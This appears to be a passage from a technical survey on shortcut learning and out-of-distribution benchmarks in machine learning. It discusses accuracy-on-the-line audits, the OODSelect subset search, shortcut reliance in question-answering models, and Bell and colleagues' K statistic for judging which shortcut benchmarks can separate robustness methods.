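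With unlimited data and no penalty, ERM on a linear score weights the features in proportion to $\mu$ and $\nu$. Its accuracy on the test data is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu^2+\nu\nu'}{\sqrt{\mu^2+\nu^2}}\right)$$

A classifier that uses only the stable feature is right with probability $\Phi(\mu)$ everywhere. ERM does worse than this stable rule exactly when

$$\nu'<\nu\cdot\frac{\mu}{\mu+\sqrt{\mu^2+\nu^2}}$$

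The fraction on the right is always below one half. ERM is therefore always worse than the stable rule when the shortcut reverses ($\nu'<0$), but when the shortcut keeps its direction, ERM is worse only if the shortcut loses more than half of its strength. The table uses $\mu=\nu=1$, so each feature alone is right 84.1% of the time in training, and ERM, which combines them, is right 92.1% of the time.

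| Shortcut's strength in the test, ν′ | Shortcut alone | ERM | Stable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.7 | 75.8% | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| 0.41 | 66.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.2 | 57.9% | 80.2% | 84.1% |
| −1 | 15.9% | 50.0% | 84.1% |

In Li's two-feature model, ERM could have an advantage only while the shortcut was more reliable than the stable feature. Here ERM keeps its advantage until the shortcut's reliability falls to 66%, even though the stable feature's stays at 84%, because ERM uses the shortcut as additional evidence instead of relying on it alone. Many real shifts probably weaken a shortcut without reversing it, which is one way ERM can match or beat the specialised methods on DomainBed.

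Whether the line disappears under a harmful shift depends on which models are in the plot. In the row with $\nu'=0.2$, ERM loses to the stable rule by 4 points. Suppose a researcher plots a hundred models that all combine the features as ERM does, but with different amounts of extra noise in their scores. The noise shrinks both of a model's probit accuracies by the same factor, so the points lie exactly on a rising line with a slope of 0.6, even though the shift is harmful.

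The stable rule would stand out in this plot because its OOD accuracy is 84.1%, whereas the line predicts 72.6% for a model with the same ID accuracy. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues define accuracy on the line as a relation that holds for every model, so a single stable model is enough to break it. But a plot contains only the models that someone has trained. If they all rely on the shortcut to the same degree, the plot cannot show how much OOD accuracy they lose by doing so.

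There is evidence that the selection of models matters in practice. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Teney and colleagues, which found that some real datasets show other patterns when the models selected are more diverse.

### Using the line to audit benchmarks

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited the leading OOD datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line, so they call these datasets misspecified for evaluating robustness to shortcuts. They also list the few datasets without this problem and suggest using natural interventions, such as a pandemic, to find more. A pandemic could, for example, change which patients a hospital X-rays, and so change any relation between scanner type and diagnosis.

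FMoW is a plausible case of misspecification, since its line is nearly perfect and its test pictures do not reverse the correlations found in training. The test pictures in the benchmark *Spawrious* do reverse them, and there ERM came last, on average 7.3 points behind the best method, under the same tuning procedure that had produced ties on DomainBed.

The audit is better at finding flawed test sets than at confirming good ones. If a harmful shift always breaks the line, then an unbroken line across a suitably varied set of models shows that the shift is not harmful. A broken line is much weaker evidence that the shift is harmful, because other things can break it too, as noise did on CIFAR-10, where nobody had reversed a shortcut.

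Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, together with nuisance features, can also be enough to make ID and OOD accuracy negatively correlated. They prove a lower bound on the OOD error of a linear classifier under these conditions and demonstrate the effect on synthetic and real data. Larger training sets did not remove the negative correlation and sometimes made it worse.

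The mechanism may be memorisation, as in Qiao and Low's experiments with label noise. The weights that fit wrong labels may do little damage while the irrelevant inputs behave as they did in training, but a lot of damage once those inputs shift. More data would bring more wrong labels to fit, which would explain why adding data does not help. Shortcuts can also contribute. Sanyal and colleagues note that shortcuts tend to overshadow more complex stable features, which leaves a large space of nuisance features.

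### Searching for pictures that better models get wrong

An audit of whole test sets can also miss a harmful shift that affects only some of the pictures. Suppose three models classify pictures of ten cows, six on grass and four on sand, and the models with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy rely more on the landscape.

| Model | ID accuracy | Cows on grass, out of 6 | Cows on sand, out of 4 | All cows, out of 10 |
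|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 80% | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 90% | 6 | 1 | 7 |

Over the ten pictures, higher ID accuracy goes with higher OOD accuracy. On the cows that stand on sand, it goes with lower accuracy. Anyone with a record of the landscapes could find this by sorting the pictures, but most benchmarks have no such record. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore developed OODSelect, which searches for the second group using only the models' right and wrong answers:

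1. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each benchmark, varying the architecture, pretraining and hyperparameters, and measured each model's ID accuracy.
2. They recorded the OOD answers in a matrix with one row per model and one column per test example, with a 1 for a right answer and a 0 for a wrong one.
3. They fixed the number of examples to select, $k$, and gave each test example $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1. A model's accuracy on the selection is the weighted average of its row.
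4. They adjusted the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the selection as low as possible:

$$\min_{s\in[0,1]^d}\ \text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\,\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{\,s}\big)+\lambda\Big(k-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

5. They used 60% of the models for this search and 20% to choose among its results, and calculated the final correlation on the remaining 20%.

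Both accuracies are on the probit scale, and the term with $\lambda$ keeps the selection close to the chosen size. There are up to 146,722 test examples, too many to try every subset, so the search finds a good selection but not necessarily the best.

The largest effect was on chest X-rays. The models learned from four datasets to tell scans with any abnormal finding from scans with none, and were tested on a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 test scans, but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000.

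The next table shows the largest selection on each benchmark with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. It uses the paper's detailed results, which differ slightly from the X-ray figures just given. The last column uses Spearman's correlation, which compares only the models' ranks, so a few unusual models affect it less.

| Test set | Correlation, all examples | Largest selection | Correlation, selection | Rank correlation, selection |
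|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| VLCS, LabelMe pictures | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Terra Incognita, one camera | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

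The percentages here are each selection's size divided by the size of the full test set, because the paper's own percentages are inconsistent. The X-ray selection is listed as 75% in one place and 77% in another. For Terra Incognita, the text describes a 30% selection with a clearly negative correlation, but in the detailed results the correlation has weakened to −0.26 by 29%. For PACS, the correlation reaches 0.01 at 60% of the sketches according to the text, but in the detailed results it reaches 0.01 at 750 sketches (19%) and is about 0.5 by 60%.

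The evidence is uneven across benchmarks. For PACS and hospital 5, the rank correlation is positive, so the negative results depend on a minority of models with unusually high or low accuracy. The PACS result, −0.30 with a standard error of 0.17, is also less than two standard errors from zero, and Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn that a selection as small as the one from PACS may not be informative. The chest X-rays and CivilComments provide much stronger evidence. The preprint says that accuracy on the line "is often" an artifact of aggregation. The abstract of the conference version says that it "can be" one, and this more cautious wording fits these results better.

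### Whether the search could produce the pattern by itself

A search through thousands of pictures for a negative correlation will probably find one, even in random data. If every picture were easier for better models, a few good models in a finite set would still, by chance, get some pictures wrong that a few bad models got right, and a search could collect those pictures. That negative correlation should vanish with other models, because the same chance errors would not recur. The final correlations therefore come from models that were not used in the search.

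Models of similar design might share the same chance quirks, so Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also split the models by family, using ResNets, for example, only in the search or only in the final test. This changed the strength of the correlations but not the conclusion. Random selections of the same size gave about the same positive correlation as the full test set. Independent searches for selections of different sizes also picked more of the same pictures than chance would produce.

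These checks are strong evidence that the selected examples share something real, at least for the X-rays and CivilComments. It is less clear how many examples are affected. Suppose each extra point of ID accuracy lowers the success rate by one point on 40% of the examples and raises it by two points on the other 60%. Accuracy on the full test set then rises by 0.8 points. But accuracy still falls on a selection containing all of the first group and a quarter of the second, which is 55% of the test set. The search can therefore add ordinary examples to a selection until the correlation is barely negative.

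In the X-ray results, the correlation is −0.99 for 30,000 scans and −0.97 for 40,000, then weakens to −0.83 at 50,000 and about zero at 60,000. So 77% is at the upper end, and better models probably do worse on a smaller share of the scans. The correlation also measures only how consistently accuracy falls, so at −0.99 the best model could score 20 points below the worst or just half a point below.

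A negative correlation also does not show that a shortcut is the cause, because wrong labels can produce one too. Suppose a picture of a cow is labelled "camel". A good model calls it a cow and is marked wrong, while a poor model is more likely to mistake it for a camel and be marked right. A search for pictures that better models get wrong would favour mislabelled pictures, and the same pattern would appear in held-out models.

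As one control for difficulty and label noise, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues select the pictures that the most models got wrong. Small selections of this kind had correlations near zero. But if nearly every model fails on a picture, accuracy hardly varies, so there is little variation to correlate. These selections would also miss mislabelled pictures on which models disagree. For hospital 5, the control also gave clearly negative correlations at some selection sizes. With 2,500 pictures, its rank correlation was −0.74, compared with 0.26 for OODSelect.

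Another of their experiments provides better evidence against label errors, although they didn't design it to. They tested vision-language models, which match images with text, without training them on any of the benchmarks. On every image benchmark, these models' accuracy on the pictures OODSelect had chosen correlated positively with their ID accuracy, including 0.94 on the X-rays and 0.62 on VLCS. If the labels were wrong, better vision-language models should have scored lower on those pictures too. The pattern therefore seems to come from what models learn on the ID data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't show vision-language models are robust, because the models may have seen neither set of pictures in training, or both.

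The models aren't necessarily learning a shortcut from the ID data, though. The X-ray datasets differ in their annotation guidelines, so a model that learns the guidelines of the four training datasets more precisely will do better on ID data and worse on MIMIC-CXR scans labelled by a different rule. Its accuracy on those scans would fall even if it used only signs of disease.

Describing the selected pictures can suggest a cause. Those from Terra Incognita include bobcats that are half hidden or photographed in infrared, while the pictures left out show centred bobcats in daylight. Among the X-rays, the label "Pleural Other" was more common in the selected scans than in the full set (68% against 61%). The share of scans without findings hardly differed, which at least rules out the simple explanation that the search picked mostly healthy or mostly sick patients.

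For the other image sets, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues asked AI models to describe how the selected pictures differed from the rest. They consider the results inconsistent, and some are hard to believe. One description of the selected PACS pictures, which are all sketches, was "extreme weather conditions". Confirming that models use a feature such as daylight as a shortcut would still require edited pictures.

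By construction, models with lower ID accuracy tend to do better on the selections, so a new method could score higher on them by learning less. A result on a selection therefore means little unless it is reported with the method's ID accuracy and its accuracy on the full test set.

### Question-answering datasets that share shortcuts

Researchers have already identified several shortcuts in text, so they can measure how much models rely on them and compare that with OOD accuracy. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for models that answer questions by selecting a phrase from a passage. All the models were trained on SQuAD, a standard dataset for this task. Five were among the most downloaded on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and Štefánik and colleagues trained the others.

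They studied five shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase near words from the question, or a name of the type the question asks for. For each shortcut, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it could not. They measured a model's reliance on a shortcut as the relative drop in its accuracy from the first group to the second. They ranked the models by average reliance, and again by accuracy on each of five other datasets that earlier work had used as out-of-distribution tests.

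The middle column of the table gives Kendall's $\tau$, which measures how well the rankings agree. A value of 0.70 means that two rankings put about 85% of pairs of models in the same order, and 0.09 means about 55%, little better than chance. For the last column, Štefánik and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa-Large separately on each dataset and measured its reliance on SQuAD's shortcuts.

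| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Reliance after training on it (relative drop, %) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | 15.3 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.78 | 2.8 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1 |
| SQuAD (ID) | 0.70 | 3.2 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2 |

(A figure in the paper gives slightly lower agreement for TriviaQA and AdversarialQA, 0.81 and 0.76.)

SearchQA and NaturalQuestions predicted models' reliance on shortcuts much less well than an ordinary ID test did. NewsQA's ranking of models matched their ranking by shortcut reliance fairly well overall, but not at the top. The model that scored best on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could rely on shortcuts 23% more than the least reliant model.

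The last column suggests why an OOD test can miss the problem. Models trained on the other datasets also learned SQuAD's shortcuts, and those trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA relied on them about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD. Those datasets evidently contain the shortcuts too, so a model that uses them can score well on both the ID and the OOD test.

Shared shortcuts cannot be the whole explanation, because models learn them more strongly from TriviaQA than from any other dataset except SearchQA, yet TriviaQA gives the best ranking. Štefánik and colleagues found no clear relation between the two columns. They suspect that unusual formatting is part of the reason, since SearchQA passages contain section separators and NaturalQuestions passages contain in-text references. A test on either dataset might mainly measure how well a model handles the format.

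The high agreement for some datasets may also come from general ability. A strong model tends to answer more questions of every kind correctly, including those that no shortcut can solve, so it will have both a high OOD score and a small drop. The questions without a usable shortcut may also be harder for other reasons, which would favour strong models. To separate ability from reliance on the shortcut, one could rewrite individual passages so that the shortcut leads to a wrong phrase while the correct answer stays in place.

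## An audit of which shortcut benchmarks can separate methods

Salaudeen and colleagues ask whether a benchmark's test data make the shortcut harmful. A benchmark whose test data do so can still be useless for comparing methods, because all the methods score the same on it or because its ranking of them holds nowhere else. Bell and colleagues checked eight popular benchmarks for both problems. The datasets came from the software library SubpopBench. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used this library to train more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets.

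### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

Bell and colleagues used Yang and colleagues' published worst-group accuracies to calculate how well the methods' results agreed between each pair of benchmarks. The results on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly. The results on Waterbirds disagreed outright with those on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects, animals and plants in six contexts such as grass and water. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which refits the last layer on balanced data, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

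The methods averaged 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, with standard deviations of about 6 points on both, so the disagreement did not come from scores clustering near 100%. Published results for the WILDS datasets showed similar disagreements.

One likely reason is that the datasets pose different problems. Yang and colleagues distinguish spurious correlations from rare attributes, rare classes, and attributes that appear only in the test data. They list a spurious correlation for Waterbirds and CelebA but not for NICO++, where at least one combination of object and context has no training pictures. A method that gives small groups more weight cannot help there, because the missing combination has no examples to reweight.

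Luck may be another reason. In Bell and colleagues' own runs, three methods scored 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78% on NICO++. All three scores are multiples of 1/45, which is what we would expect if the worst group had 15 test pictures and each method ran three times. The best of the three would then beat the worst by two answers out of 45. If the worst group is that small, much of the ranking on NICO++ could be noise, and its negative correlation with Waterbirds is weaker evidence than it seems.

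### Three requirements

Bell and colleagues propose that a shortcut benchmark should make ERM fail (ERM failure), give different methods different scores (discriminative power), and agree with similar benchmarks (convergent validity).

The audit measures ERM failure as the standard deviation of an ERM model's accuracy across groups. If it is close to zero, there is no real worst group for a method to improve. The audit measures discriminative power as the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across 22 methods, including ERM. Each method was tested with 16 random combinations of settings, and the combination with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data was run three times.

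Convergent validity is harder to measure because it requires a way to say which benchmarks are similar. Two benchmarks should give similar comparisons of methods if the shortcut makes their tasks harder to about the same degree. Bell and colleagues measure that degree with a statistic called $K$. For each benchmark, they plot its correlation with every other benchmark against the difference in $K$ and fit a straight line. A steeper fall means higher convergent validity, and a value of 0.41 means that the correlation drops by 0.41 for each unit of difference in $K$.

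### What K measures

To calculate $K$, Bell and colleagues train the same network twice. One version uses ERM. The other uses a reweighted loss, in which each example counts in inverse proportion to the size of its group. In Waterbirds, a picture from the smallest group, with 56 examples, counts about 62 times as much as one from the largest, with 3,498. This discourages the network from relying on the background, because mistakes on birds with a misleading background become expensive. $K$ then compares how well the two networks predict the labels of the worst test group:

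$$K=\log\frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}\mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}},M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}\mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}},M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

Here $X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}$ and $Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}$ are the worst group's pictures and labels, $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the reweighted network, and $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is the ordinary one. Bell and colleagues call $K$ a Bayes factor, although a Bayes factor normally averages over all the weights a model could have, whereas $K$ compares two particular trained networks.

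The paper does not state whether the log-likelihoods are sums over the group or averages per picture. The values, which lie between −0.47 and 2.39, only make sense as averages. If the Waterbirds value of 1.32 were a sum over even a hundred pictures, the two networks' probabilities would differ by only about 1% per picture.

Read as an average, 1.32 means that the reweighted network assigns the correct label about $e^{1.32}\approx3.7$ times the probability that ERM does. If ERM typically gave a waterbird on land a 20% chance of being a waterbird, the reweighted network would give it about 75%. For CelebA, where $K$ is 2.39, the ratio is about 11.

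$K$ is computed from probabilities, so it can reflect shortcut attraction even when no predicted label changes. It is also sensitive to a few confident mistakes. Suppose the two networks agree on nine pictures out of ten, and on the tenth ERM gives the correct label a probability of one in a million while the reweighted network gives it one half. The difference on the tenth picture alone would make $K$ about 1.3.

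### Why mutual information is not enough

A simpler measure of a shortcut's strength is the mutual information between the label $Y$ and the recorded attribute $A$, such as the background:

$$I(Y;A)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(Y\mid A)}{P(Y)}\right]$$

The fraction compares the probability of an example's label given its background with the label's overall probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages the logarithm over all examples. Mutual information is zero when label and background are independent, and grows as each becomes more predictive of the other. It depends only on how often each label occurs with each background, so it measures whether the shortcut is present, but not how easily a network learns the shortcut or the stable feature.

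Bell and colleagues altered Waterbirds to show how the mutual information and $K$ differ. When they covered the backgrounds in random noise, the mutual information stayed the same, but $K$ fell because the networks could no longer use the background much. When they put the noise on the birds, $K$ rose. Making the backgrounds agree with the labels more often raised both measures.

Two purpose-built datasets show this even more directly. Citybirds replaces the land and water backgrounds of Waterbirds with rural and urban scenes. In Animals vs. Plants (AvP), the label is animal or plant and the attribute is whether the photograph comes from Asia or Europe. Both datasets have the same number of pictures in each group as Waterbirds, so the mutual information between label and attribute is identical in all three. $K$ is 1.32 for Waterbirds and Citybirds but only 0.22 for AvP, where the continent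 is hard to tell from the photograph.

$K$ was fairly insensitive to how it was calculated. Replacing the reweighted network with one trained by GroupDRO gave values that correlated with the originals at 0.97 across benchmarks and altered datasets. Changing the learning rate or batch size gave correlations above 0.9. Benchmarks therefore keep roughly the same relative positions under these changes, but an individual value could still move.

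A low $K$ is more seriously ambiguous, because it can mean either that ERM ignores the shortcut or that reweighting does not stop a network from using it. On a task with the geometric skew described earlier, a reweighted network trained for long enough might follow the shortcut as much as ERM does, which would bring $K$ close to zero. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), a study of fine-tuning, reports a related problem with balancing classes instead of groups. Giving the smaller class more weight can lower worst-group accuracy as training goes on. Bell and colleagues stop training once the validation loss converges, which may limit the problem.

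### Which benchmarks met the requirements

The table leaves out NICO++, for which the paper's results are incomplete. The task in MetaShift is to classify pictures as cats or dogs, with indoor and outdoor scenes as the shortcut. MultiNLI is a language-inference dataset in which negation words are the shortcut. CheXpert contains chest X-rays grouped by the patients' race and gender. The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points.

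| Benchmark | ERM's spread across groups | Spread across methods | K | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetBG | 0.65 | 2.16 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 6.47 | 2.96 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| MultiNLI | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.15 | −0.04 |
| Waterbirds | 12.65 | 5.31 | 1.32 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 15.57 | 11.01 | 1.32 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 19.40 | 8.06 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
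| CelebA | 23.61 | 13.90 | 2.39 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 31.52 | 22.94 | 1.35 | 0.33 |
| Colored MNIST | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.80 | 0.24 |

ImageNetBG, a set of photographs in nine classes with backgrounds as the intended shortcut, meets none of the requirements. ERM is about equally accurate on all its groups, reweighting has no effect, and the methods' scores lie close together. ERM's accuracy varies across groups about twenty times as much on Waterbirds as on ImageNetBG, and more than thirty times as much on CelebA. The methods' scores also differ more on those two datasets.

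The missing background labels in SubpopBench explain the result for ImageNetBG. Methods that need groups use the nine classes instead. The training set's 183,006 pictures divide exactly by nine, which suggests that the classes are equal in size. If they are, reweighting gives every picture the same weight and is identical to ERM. $K$ would then be close to zero whatever the networks did with the backgrounds. In the *MiMu* experiments described earlier, networks trained on ImageNet-9 relied heavily on backgrounds. So this version of ImageNetBG is a poor test of methods, though networks may well use its shortcut.

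Bell and colleagues report a strong correlation between the two spreads, without giving a number. For the ten benchmarks in the table, the correlation is 0.93, or 0.81 without CheXpert and Colored MNIST, which have the largest values. One would expect this if methods differ mainly in how much they raise accuracy on a group where ERM does badly. Bell and colleagues suspect that there could be benchmarks where ERM and all the other methods fail equally, but they did not find one. Hidayat's digits come close when each digit has only four photographs, since averaging eight networks raised ERM's low accuracy by less than 5 points.

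CheXpert shows why a high $K$ should be interpreted carefully. Its $K$ is 1.35, but this is weak evidence that the networks use race or gender as a shortcut. Yang and colleagues list rare attributes and rare classes among the dataset's problems, but not spurious correlation. The smallest group has only 506 of the 167,093 training scans, and reweighting could help a group that small simply by increasing its influence on training.

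MultiNLI fails only on convergent validity, and the case against it is not very strong. Most of the benchmarks available for comparison with it contain images, but $K$ comes from BERT for the text datasets and from ResNet-50 for the image datasets, and Bell and colleagues warn against comparing values from different networks. They add that their result criticises the use of MultiNLI for a purpose it was not built for, not the dataset itself.

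The way $K$ is defined may also explain some of the convergent validity. A high $K$ means that reweighting helps the worst group, and several of the 22 methods work by reweighting or resampling, so the same methods will tend to do well on any two benchmarks with high $K$. Waterbirds and Citybirds, which have the highest convergent validity, are also near-copies of each other.

### Groups that differ without a shortcut

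AvP serves as a control. Bell and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of a pretrained ResNet-50 to tell Asia from Europe, and it did no better than chance, while a similar classifier easily separated animals from plants. Continent is as strongly correlated with the label in AvP as background is with bird type in Waterbirds, but a network can hardly use continent as a shortcut.

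ERM's accuracy still had a standard deviation of 6.47 points across the four groups, about half that on Waterbirds. The smallest group has only 56 training examples, one class is much more common than the other, and some groups may contain harder pictures. Any of these could lower a group's accuracy without a shortcut. A gap between groups is therefore not enough to show that the model used a shortcut, and part of the gap on Waterbirds probably has the same causes.

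$K$ was 0.22, so reweighting raised the typical probability of the correct label by about a quarter. If the continent really is unreadable, rebalancing alone contributes roughly this much in a dataset with these group sizes. A linear classifier failed to read the continent, but a fully trained network might succeed. $K$ is far higher for Waterbirds and slightly lower for MetaShift. The spread across methods is almost the same on MetaShift as on AvP, although Bell and colleagues count MetaShift among the valid benchmarks.

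They set no cut-offs for the requirements. AvP passes on discriminative power with a spread of 2.96 and ImageNetBG fails with 2.16, but the method includes no rule for where the line between those values should fall.

### Choosing a method by the nearest benchmark

Bell and colleagues also propose using $K$ to choose a method for a new dataset. Someone could calculate the dataset's $K$, find the benchmark with the closest value, and adopt the method that did best there. They tested this by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new one. The last, Dollar Street, contains pictures of household objects from different parts of the world. They compared choosing by $K$ with two alternatives. One was GroupDRO, the method with the best average over all benchmarks. The other was ReSample, which draws examples from small groups more often and had the best average over valid benchmarks only.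 The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| New dataset | Best on all benchmarks | Best on valid benchmarks | Best on closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22 | 85.37 | 87.41 |
| CheXpert | 71.82 | 74.21 | 73.95 |
| Citybirds | 89.46 | 88.16 | 88.52 |
| Colored MNIST | 70.83 | 70.99 | 71.09 |
| MetaShift | 75.90 | 80.00 | 72.31 |
| NICO++ | 33.33 | 35.56 | 35.56 |
| Waterbirds | 84.79 | 85.57 | 86.68 |
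| Dollar Street | 58.65 | 58.81 | 59.25 |
| Average | 71.50 | 72.33 | 71.85 |

The closest benchmark gave the best result in five of the eight cases, counting the tie on NICO++. Compared with the average over valid benchmarks, it did better five times, worse twice and the same once. If wins and losses were equally likely, there would be at least five wins in the seven untied cases 23% of the time, and several of the wins are by less than half a point.

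Selecting a method by its results on the closest benchmark comes second on average accuracy because of MetaShift, where the selected method did 7.7 points worse than ReSample. The closest valid benchmark to MetaShift was Colored MNIST, whose $K$ of 0.80 is not very close to MetaShift's 0.18. The scores on MetaShift are also noisy. All three are multiples of 1/195, which would fit three runs with a worst group of 65 pictures, so 7.7 points would then be five pictures per run. The experiment weakly supports discarding invalid benchmarks before averaging, which helped on six of nine datasets, but it cannot settle whether matching on $K$ is better still.

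Dollar Street's low $K$ may be more useful than the method the benchmark selected. Vision models do worse on pictures from outside the West, and Bell and colleagues take the low $K$ as a sign that shortcuts are mostly not the cause. If so, methods for avoiding shortcuts may do little to help.

### What the spread between methods consists of

The standard deviation is a crude measure of how well a benchmark separates methods, as Bell and colleagues acknowledge, because a single outlier can inflate it. If 21 methods scored 80% and one scored 55%, the standard deviation would be about 5.3 points, the same as on Waterbirds, but the benchmark would have separated only one method from the rest. Nor does the standard deviation show whether the same differences would appear in another run. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds in the published scores, but LISA, which mixes pairs of training examples,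 was best in Bell and colleagues' own runs.

The standard deviation also doesn't show which kinds of methods a benchmark separates. GroupDRO, ReSample, ReWeight and CRT did consistently well, and Yang and colleagues class the last three as methods for imbalanced data. SubpopBench also includes IRM, CORAL and MMD, which are designed to learn features that are stable across domains, but none of them came first on any of the eleven benchmarks. Rebalancing methods can evidently score well on these benchmarks, but it remains unclear how well the benchmarks separate one invariant-learning method from another.

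Using group labels for tuning can also produce large differences. A comparison in *SAGE* (2026) lists JTT, a method that retrains on examples an earlier network got wrong, at 81.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA with group labels in the validation data and 40.6% without them. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses group labels to choose every final model, even for methods designed to work without them. This makes the comparison fairer, but it does not show how the methods would perform when no group labels are available. Yang and colleagues found that choosing models by worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, worked surprisingly well.

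Even with labels, small validation groups make tuning unreliable. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) attributes erratic results for some correction methods to validation sets with only two examples in each minority group.

ERM's score on Waterbirds also varies between papers. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 64.9% for ERM, while Puli and colleagues got about 71% and Qiao and Low got 81.5%. A method that scores 80% would beat the first of these results by about 15 points and fall 1.5 points short of the last. Whether ERM fails therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the dataset. Whether a benchmark should require ERM to fail is a separate question.

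### Other networks and unrecorded shortcuts

The image results all come from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, which is still a common choice. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), for example, uses it for both Waterbirds and CelebA. But results for this network may not hold for others. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) added a watermark that acts as a shortcut in ImageNet, and ResNet-50 lost 26.7 points of accuracy, while the average model lost 10.7. Anyone using a different network would have to recalculate $K$. *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (2023) objects to pretraining itself, arguing that it prevents an accurate evaluation of robust methods.

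Waterbirds and CelebA also cover a narrow range of problems. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023) points out that both have two classes with two groups each, and a shortcut that networks learn very early in training. Methods that must infer the groups do worse when the network learns the shortcut later. So even if these two datasets separate methods widely, the ranking may not apply to shortcuts that networks learn later.

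All of the measurements also depend on whether the right attribute was recorded. When Bell and colleagues deliberately changed some of the recorded backgrounds in Waterbirds, $K$ became less able to detect the shortcut. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* finds that the group labels in standard benchmarks do not fully capture the shortcuts in the data. If a network relies on an unrecorded shortcut, every group may contain some pictures where the shortcut helps and others where it hurts. ERM's accuracy could then be similar across groups, and the benchmark would fail the first requirement even though ERM was using a shortcut.

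CelebA has the highest $K$, but Bell and colleagues argue that nobody should use it for benchmarking, because its shortcut is a binary gender that annotators assigned from a person's appearance. They think this reinforces views about gender that could harm people who do not fit the categories.

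## How to build a benchmark around the shortcuts models use

Bell and colleagues audited existing benchmarks. Someone building a new one can ask four questions about a candidate task: whether the shortcut is present in the training data, whether ERM uses it, whether using it lowers the test score, and whether scores differ between methods. The table gives the answers for cases from the earlier sections.

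| Case | Shortcut present? | Does ERM use it? | Does the test punish its use? | Do the scores separate methods? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST without label noise | Yes | Hardly | Yes | No |
| Digits on photographs, 32 or more per digit | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Barely |
| Animals vs. Plants | Yes | Probably not | It would | Barely |
| Two-feature model, both features equally reliable in the test | Yes | Yes | No | No |
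| Digits on photographs, four per digit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Barely |
| Colored MNIST, settings chosen on training domains | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| PACS | Probably | Nobody has tested it | Unknown | Barely |
| Two-feature model, shortcut weaker in the test but still the better feature | Yes | Yes | No, it rewards it | Yes, with ERM first |
| Colored MNIST, settings chosen on the test domain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
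| Sentence pairs with an artificial token that is never right | Yes | On some pairs | Yes | Yes |
| Waterbirds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in an order that varies between studies |

The first seven rows are ties or near-ties, for different reasons. A harsher test set would break the tie in the two-feature model, but not on Colored MNIST without label noise, where ERM has almost no fault to correct. With four photographs per digit, ensembling is too weak to help much. Choosing settings on the training domains hides any difference on Colored MNIST. The cause of the tie on PACS is unknown.

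### Five checks before comparing methods

A designer can find out which of these situations a new task is in before running any invariant-learning method:

1. Train a model on the shortcut alone. If it cannot beat chance, there is no usable shortcut.
2. Alter the shortcut and nothing else, and see whether ERM's predictions change. If they don't, the task may serve as a control, but it cannot rank methods by how well they avoid the shortcut.
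3. Score the shortcut-only model on the test set, next to a model that sees only the stable feature. If the shortcut-only model does as well or better, the shift is not harmful.
4. Train a reference model of the same kind as ERM that cannot use the shortcut. Its lead over ERM is the headroom.
5. Compare the headroom with the variation between training runs that differ only in their random seed.

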